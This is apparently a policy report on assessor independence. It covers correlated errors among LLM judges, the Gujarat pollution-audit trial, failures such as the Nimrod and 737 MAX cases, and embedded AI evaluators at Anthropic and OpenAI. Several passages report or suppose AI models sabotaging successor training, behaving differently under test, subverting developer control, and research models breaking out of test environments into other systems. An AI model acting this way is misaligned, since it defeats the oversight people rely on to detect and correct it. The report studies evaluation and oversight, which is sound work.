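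Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult exam questions and nine models judge the written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between resemblance and marks averaged 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, because the judges also resembled accurate models more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

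The bias extends beyond a grader's preference for its own output, so using a judge from another company doesn't necessarily remove it. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern among more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options per question, models choosing randomly among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture overlapped more, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

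These models are now old, and exam questions are a poor substitute for a safety case. CAPA scores are also hard to interpret, because they correct for a model's average accuracy but not for the difficulty of each question. If the easy and hard faults in the earlier example were yes-or-no questions, two checkers picked independently would score about 0.20. Some of the similarity among capable models may therefore arise because they all get the easy questions right and have only the hard ones left to get wrong.

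A fault that both models miss is just as dangerous whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on why their mistakes overlap. If shared training causes the overlap, a model with different training should help. If the difficulty of the questions causes it, the developer needs another kind of check, such as running the code or putting it through a proof checker.

### Measuring what a second checker adds

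A team can measure how much two checkers' mistakes overlap by giving both the same known faults and counting how many both miss. Suppose it plants 300 faults and each checker misses 30. If their errors are unrelated, both should miss about three of the same faults. If the second checker also misses half of the faults the first one misses, that number rises to about 15. A count that high would be very rare if the errors were unrelated, so a test of this size can distinguish the first two rows of the two-checker table.

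The test needs a realistic mix of easy and hard faults. With the earlier figures, two checkers given only hard faults would each miss 38 percent, and both would miss the same fault 14.4 percent of the time. Because that is 0.38 × 0.38, their errors would look unrelated. The overlap appears only when the test includes both easy and hard faults, as real work does.

The team should also compare a second checker with other uses of the money. One option is to have the same person check again. When Ulery and colleagues retested fingerprint examiners, the examiners repeated only about 30 percent of their missed matches. If that held for safety reviews, hiring a new checker who missed half of what the first one missed would be a worse use of the money than having the first checker look again. Knight and Leveson complained that hardly anyone had compared N-version programming with alternatives such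 as better testing.

AI has made some of these experiments much easier to run. Littlewood and colleagues thought it impractical to estimate the difficulty of each case, because that would take many separately written programs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started using language models to produce many versions from one specification. The same approach would work for AI checkers. A developer could run 50 checkers on several hundred known faults, estimate *m*(*x*) for each fault, and see which pairs of models or methods miss the fewest faults in common.

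Such tests can't support claims of very low joint miss rates. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that two checkers together miss fewer than one fault in a million would take about three million faults, with none missed by both. Butler and Finelli likewise argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability required of life-critical systems, no feasible experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. So even if two checkers each miss only one fault in a thousand, a safety case shouldn't multiply those rates to claim that both will miss only one in a million.

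## Does it matter who chooses and pays the assessor?

Two checkers with different training and tools may still approve the same flawed design if both want the developer's next contract. In most industries, the company being assessed chooses and pays the assessor. Some people think reputation, liability and accreditation still keep assessors honest. Others think the relationship with the client distorts what assessors find, so someone else should choose them, pay them or both.

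The case for letting a company choose and pay its assessor, as is usual, is that an assessor's approval is worth paying for only while regulators, insurers and customers trust it. An assessment firm with hundreds of clients risks losing all of them if it approves a dangerous product for one. Victims can also sue the firm, and an accreditation body can withdraw its recognition. The company under assessment also tends to know which assessors understand its technology. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the main experiment that supports the critics, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), but they accept part of this argument. They think auditors have better incentives in markets with only a few large firms, and they found some evidence that pollution auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

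These deterrents are weak when failures are rare. Suppose a client brings an assessor $200,000 in profit a year for ten years. Approving the client's flawed dam would cost the assessor $50 million if the dam collapsed, but the chance of that in ten years is only 2 percent. The expected loss is $1 million, half the $2 million profit from the client. Few assessors would make this calculation, but an honest one may favor the client without noticing. Bazerman and others, cited by Duflo and colleagues, argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests.

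Letting the client choose the assessor makes this worse, because the honesty of the typical assessor then matters less than that of the most lenient one. If one assessor in ten would approve the flawed dam, a company that can approach ten assessors has a 65 percent chance of finding at least one who would.

### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who measured air and water pollution in three seasons of the year and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480)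 on average for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they hadn't made.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits by private firms. The researchers picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

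- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which covered the measurements and left a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

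Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had no reason to expect it. The first two rows of this table concern particulates, such as soot, in the plants' chimneys:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
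| All pollutants: extra readings that auditors reported as within the limit, compared with re-checks | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the particulate limit, but 59 percent of the re-check readings exceeded it. Auditors reported most readings as just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

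The audit firms knew how to measure pollution and did it properly when they had a reason to, so lack of skill can't explain the false reports. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once, and those 15 reported compliance less often at the plants where the new rules applied.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a 28 percent reduction. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, at the plants that had polluted most. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which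 could be due to chance.

How the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300.

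The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Without random assignment, plants would still hire their auditors, who would then have a reason to be known as lenient even if their work was re-checked. And auditors whose fee doesn't cover the measurements will skip them, whoever appointed them.

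Some evidence hints at the separate effects. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, although actual pollution was probably falling. But the researchers did not randomise the start of accuracy pay, so something else may have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a surprise re-check there.

### Four failures

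Nobody can rerun a disaster with a different assessor, so it is harder to tell there whether independence or competence was missing.

QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, worked for the Ministry of Defence and not for the manufacturer, BAE Systems. According to the summary of the official inquiry, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", and deliberately withheld this from the ministry. These hazards included the risk of the fire that destroyed the aircraft in 2006. QinetiQ sent a badly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and signed off BAE's work without having read any of its reports. The ministry's team later rated the fire risk "tolerable".

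QinetiQ needed to read the reports to notice the open hazards, but it didn't need more independence from BAE. The inquiry describes QinetiQ's approach as "fundamentally lax and compliant", and also blames a general belief that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. The ministry's team shared that belief, so having the ministry as the customer did nothing to correct it.

Boeing's case is closer to a pure failure of independence, because an assessor was competent enough to see a problem but worked for the company that would have had to pay to fix it. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. A congressional report quoted by AirInsight describes these "authorized representatives" as Boeing staff with special permission to act on the agency's behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software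 called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The congressional investigators found several cases in which representatives had not passed important safety information to the FAA. Business Jet Traveler reports that one representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but not with the FAA, and that the concerns did not lead to adequate design changes.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) also blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, which were a failure of competence. A public salary did not guarantee independence, since FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report. FAA head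 Stephen Dickson had told Congress that the certification system was not broken, though Good Morning America notes that he saw room for improvement.

At Brumadinho in Brazil, a dam holding mining waste collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD had certified it as safe four months earlier, according to The Brazilian Report, and almost 1,200 people affected brought a claim against the company in Germany. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) charged the dam's owner, Vale, with manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates. Its complaint alleges that Vale pressured some auditors and removed others who would not cooperate. One auditor allegedly promised favourable declarations in return for lucrative contracts, if Vale also took long-term measures that both knew would not remove the immediate danger.

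Claims Journal's *Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay $56 Million* (2023) reports that Vale settled without admitting or denying the charges, so no court tested them in that case. If they are true, more competence wouldn't have helped, because both the auditors who refused and the one who made the deal understood the danger. Vale's ability to replace auditors would then have done more harm than the fee, because it let Vale remove the people who had reached the right answer.

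The case of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) is different because PIP was deceiving its assessor. It filled implants with industrial-grade silicone, and more than 400,000 women in 68 countries received them before they were withdrawn in 2010, according to FDAnews. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) explains that PIP itself had commissioned TÜV Rheinland as its "notified body", an organisation that checks medical devices against European rules. TÜV Rheinland argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants.

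France's highest court took a stricter view in 2018. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the court reasoned that TÜV Rheinland's subcontractor should have investigated further because it had stated that it checked PIP's raw-material records. PIP had clearly bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold, so it must have filled some with something else. The court based its reasoning on diligence, not bias. Still, an assessor whom the client can replace has little reason to look further than the rules require.

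The PIP litigation also suggests that liability is a weak deterrent. A French court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported. After the 2018 ruling, the cases went back to the appeal courts. The Paris court cleared the company in the cases of women who had received implants before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). Other appeal courts reached very different decisions, and TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes four more rulings in May 2023, 13 years after the implants left the market. A manager deciding how closely to inspect a client is unlikely to give much weight to such an uncertain and distant penalty.

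### Remedies and their results

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress kept the delegation system but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA must now approve the people whom manufacturers appoint to act on its behalf. The law also forbids managers at airliner manufacturers from interfering with these people's work, whether by threatening them or by giving them conflicting duties. The Senate Commerce Committee describes one such conflict, in which an engineer had to test engines for the FAA and also prepare the same engines to pass.

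FAA approval can keep out unqualified people, but the manufacturer still employs those who are approved. The Senate committee reported that the FAA was investigating a "continued problem of undue pressure" at Boeing. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had made interference harder, but the panel still saw room for retaliation, particularly in decisions about pay and the order of furloughs. A ban on pressure also depends on people reporting it, and those who fear for their salaries may not do so.

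Rotation looks weak by itself. Gujarat's three-year limit was in force when auditors filed the false reports, and a plant that has to change auditors can pick another lenient one. Three former chairmen of the SEC supported compulsory rotation for the auditors of company accounts, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Rotation also loses what an auditor has learned about a client, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last more than a year where a client's business takes a long time to learn.

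Congress instead used the 2002 act to create a body that oversees auditors. It decides who may audit public companies, investigates their audits and sets fines. Auditors now risk penalties as well as losing a client, but the company they audit still hires them. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which credit rating agencies would get their fees upfront. A borrower could no longer withhold the fee because it disliked the rating, though it could still go to another agency next time.

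According to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), Britain's Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the Nimrod inquiry's 84 recommendations and agreed to create an independent Military Airworthiness Authority. The inquiry also recommended bringing safety cases in-house. This differs from the usual advice to hire outsiders, but it fits the inquiry's finding that the ministry had "outsourced its thinking".

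Gujarat extended parts of the trial to the whole state in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence who audits whom. Plants still pay, but at a fixed price. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the on-site re-checks had not begun four years later, and that officials were scrutinising the audit reports themselves. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. The state therefore dropped the re-checks that showed whether auditors were telling the truth, and neither J-PAL nor 3ie gives figures on the auditors' accuracy since then.

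Other states showed interest, but 3ie found that none had changed its rules by 2019. In August 2025, India's national government adopted audit rules that provide for random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises gaps in the rules' transparency and in how they allocate authority.

### From pollution readings to expert judgement

A pollution reading has a correct value, and an engineering college can check it by measuring again ten days later. An assessor's overall verdict on a reactor usually can't be checked by repeating a measurement, so paying assessors for accuracy would have to mean rewarding them for agreeing with each other. That encourages them to give the expected answer.

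Random assignment and pooled fees are easier to transfer because they don't require a known answer, but they do require enough qualified people. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas only two or three assessors might understand an unusual reactor. Choosing at random from a longer list could replace a biased expert with an unbiased assessor who misses more. A regulator can reduce this risk by choosing only from assessors who have shown that they know the technology, and by keeping each one in place for several years.

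Credit ratings resemble safety assessments more closely than pollution readings do, since a rating is an expert's judgement about a failure that may never happen. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of credit ratings. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, and companies that bring in more business may be harder to rate for other reasons. But both suggest that commercial pressure affects expert judgement as well as simple measurements.

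The 80 percent reduction in false reports probably doesn't carry over to safety assessment. Gujarat's auditors had to invent numbers to favor a client, and a re-check could expose that. A safety assessor can favor a client just by giving it the benefit of a real doubt, which is easier to justify and much harder to detect. This kind of bias might be more common than falsification, or professional pride might keep it rarer, and we can't tell which from the trial.

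The evidence is good enough to justify taking the choice of assessor away from the developer where a failure could kill many people, even if the developer still pays a fixed fee. But that would not have made QinetiQ read BAE's reports or led TÜV Rheinland to compare PIP's purchases with its sales. The re-checks are the part of the Gujarat reform most worth copying to address such lapses. A second assessor could redo a random fifth of the first one's checks of calculations, records and source documents, which usually have a right answer. If the first assessor had signed off ten flawed reports without reading them, the second would have an 89 percent chance of picking at least one.

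## How independent are the evaluators of AI companies?

The companies that build the most capable AI models usually choose their own outside evaluators. They decide what the evaluators can see, and they can often remove confidential material from a report before publication. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that some evaluators would work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators can learn far more than earlier ones, but they need the company's permission to work there.

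An evaluation usually starts when the developer invites an evaluator and the two sign a contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Payment varies. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, generally asks the developer to pay a market rate (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). METR, a nonprofit evaluator, took no payment from Anthropic for its 2026 assessment but used Anthropic's models free of charge.

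Evaluators also do different kinds of work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three: confirming the developer's own tests, testing the model by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The third is closer to contract work than to checking, but all three may be called "third-party assessment" in a press release.

### The gpt-oss review

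In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and retrain. OpenAI retrained it for harmful purposes to see whether it would become dangerously capable in biology or hacking, and asked outsiders to review the method. One of them, METR, did its review under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

OpenAI considered only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved or added to its tests, and would take no more than 14 business days to carry out. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR counted eight as adopted and one as partly addressed.

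METR's most important request for the verdict was for clear criteria for when a model's capability counts as "High", the level at which OpenAI's safety rules treat it as dangerous. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. METR could therefore help OpenAI run better tests, but it couldn't check whether the results were below the "High" threshold.

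OpenAI also asked METR to remove a comparison between the published paper and a confidential draft. METR removed it and says its conclusions didn't change. This was a small edit to a fairly favourable review, so we can infer little from it about how OpenAI would have used its right of approval on a damning one.

### Why evaluators want to work inside

Outsiders often test a finished model through an API, the connection that customers' programs use. In June 2026, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 this way on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR (2026) reports that the model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, and that the tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged the model roughly in line with earlier progress, partly because of a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

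Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why better tests of the finished model wouldn't be enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

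In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified what happened.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Then in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

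### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see this material and publish their reasoned conclusions. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

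EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools at Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's assessment, published on 5 November, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for about eleven weeks from 12 August, held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

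METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version. Anthropic's reason was that the information could "accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to give its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what that evidence showed.

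METR published conclusions that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. Anthropic had concluded in August that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also said that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. An evaluator without the private report could not have told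 the public how close Anthropic's estimate was to two.

But METR depended on Anthropic's data. Its main estimate, that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, used Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many AI benchmarks. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Without the second calculation, METR might have reported a peculiarity of Anthropic's index as a fact about Anthropic's models.

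In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss those supervisors.

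Gyges wrote in September, before METR's reports came out. The reports weaken the suspicion that METR would simply approve whatever Anthropic wrote, but they leave the point about authority unanswered. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which give each assessor the access its assessment needs. This can include saved versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with staff.

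METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that tough tests do not provoke such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

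| Term | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | What each agreed assessment needs |
| Staff and time | Six people; the first published assessment took about eleven weeks | Apollo: six people for four months |
| Payment | None for the November assessment, but free use of models | Apollo's usual policy is to charge the company a market rate |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information but can't veto conclusions | Apollo: OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
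| Explaining the gaps | METR may say whether its findings depended on redacted material | Apollo may explain how redactions limit its conclusions |
| What staff say | METR interviewed about fifteen people | Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

The last rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can report facts that only OpenAI's staff know. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find it in the records, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

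Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That pledge is looser than Altman's promise, and OpenAI has plausibly kept it. OpenAI describes this as a first phase, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to "scoped rules of access", so neither presents the arrangement as final. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman promised. It may, but the quoted terms don't commit OpenAI to providing it.

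### Competing standards

In September more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They call for evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that do no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on the findings. They want each company to admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree. They also want evaluators to have the access of a highly privileged employee, a direct line to the board, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

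The letter allows time-limited redactions to protect critical interests in intellectual property, security and privacy. Anthropic could argue that its November redactions met this condition because they concerned information useful to competitors. A company could therefore comply with the letter and still withhold most of the key evidence.

The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio have begun to use. It requires evaluators to be free of organisational or financial control by the developer and to disclose potential conflicts of interest.

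Brundage and colleagues instead make independence depend on how much confidence an audit is supposed to give. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Work | Independence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with API access and some internal information | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, logs and interviews | Waiting periods between industry and audit jobs, several sources of revenue, disclosed terms | $1 million or more |
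| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Stricter financial disclosure; the money comes from someone other than the company | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. As with IEC 61508's safety integrity levels, the checker must be more independent when the stakes are higher. An AAL-1 auditor has the lightest independence rules and also takes the company's statements largely at face value. That may be acceptable for a low-risk system, but readers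 who are told that a system was audited, and not at which level, will overestimate what the auditor could have found.

METR's work at Anthropic had features of three levels. Its access to staff and private documents resembled AAL-2's, and for this assessment it met AAL-3's condition on payment. Its time on site was closer to AAL-1's.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer make specific safety claims and the evaluator try to verify or disprove them, as an assessor would with a safety case. This produces clearer results than a general search for problems. For example, a single confirmed attempt would disprove the claim that models have never tried to subvert control during internal use. However, a developer may choose claims that are easy to defend. Apollo also warns that evaluators will achieve little if they lack resources or if their findings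 do not influence decisions.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Apollo's pilot is a shorter commitment of four months, with two planned reports.

The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious, arguing that outside assessments can complement internal testing but not replace it, because the developer's staff know their systems best and few outside organisations can do this work well. Both points are reasonable, and the first is the usual objection to independent checkers in any industry. But the Forum recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate", and its members are the companies that would decide when it is appropriate. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, by contrast, describes embedded evaluation as a complement to wider public transparency and access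 for other researchers.

### Objections to AEF-1

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 would miss many ordinary conflicts of interest. One question on its checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

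Bak-Coleman gives three examples. One member of METR's team at Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist still recorded a "No". A contributor to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, had recently worked there. A co-author of a Transluce report evaluating OpenAI's GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI.

Another gap is that a company's competitor can own a stake in its evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't by itself prohibit the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is also complicated, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. According to Mowshowitz,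 Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators' interest in future access. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company, even with no money at stake. Disclosure doesn't remove this incentive, as random assignment did in the Gujarat pollution trial.

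People involved in the forum responded to an earlier post by referring Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. That is a weak reply to these objections, but some evaluators do more than the checklist requires. METR disclosed the job talks itself, on the page that Bak-Coleman cites. Apollo's policy bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and Apollo doesn't accept separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. The published summary of the policy doesn't mention job offers.

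The gap in AEF-1's employment rules would be easy to close. It could require evaluators to disclose their employment over the past four years and any current job talks, and bar people in such talks from the evaluation. Barring everyone who has recently worked for a developer would exclude some of the people who best understand these systems, because they learned about them there. For past jobs, disclosure and a shorter waiting period are probably enough.

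### Access against independence

Critics are right that embedded evaluators can be less independent, but evaluators without their access miss a lot. Suppose a developer has 60 serious safety problems. An evaluator with only API access finds 15 and reports them all. An embedded evaluator finds 45, but a third of them stay out of its report because of redactions and its hope of being invited back. Readers still learn about 30, twice as many. The two reports would cover the same number of problems only if the embedded evaluator's report left out two thirds of what it found.

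Those numbers are invented, and treating all problems as equally important favours the embedded evaluator. A company has the most reason to resist publication of its worst problems, so the missing 15 might matter more than the other 30. So it's sensible to keep some outside evaluators who don't need the company's goodwill, even though they will find less.

Nobody has published the miss rate of an embedded evaluator. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science of AI evaluation as well as the evaluators' independence, and the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) puts the problem well. Six people with company laptops might find nearly every serious problem or hardly any. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, makes a similar point in EconoTimes, where she argues that expertise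 and repeatable tests matter alongside access. (Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.)

A known-answer test could supply some of the missing evidence. A third party could plant 20 problems in a copy of the developer's records and models, such as a monitor that skips some conversations or a model trained to cheat on certain tasks, and count how many the evaluators find. The third party would have to choose the problems, because a developer might choose easy ones. A second evaluator with the same access could also repeat part of the first one's analysis and publish whether it reached the same answer, without revealing the redacted evidence. Readers of a report like METR's would then no longer have to rely on a single organisation's word.

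## What should qualify someone to audit or evaluate AI?

The term "AI auditor" covers at least three jobs, and someone who is good at one may be useless at another. Suppose a company sells a program that reads chest X-rays, using a large general-purpose model from another developer. A management auditor checks how the company runs its AI work, for example whether anyone records the program's mistakes and acts on them, and needs to understand organisations. A product assessor checks whether the program is accurate enough and meets the law's other requirements, which takes knowledge of medical imaging and the law. A model tester finds out whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, which takes knowledge of biology and of how to draw out a model's abilities.

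### Auditing the organisation

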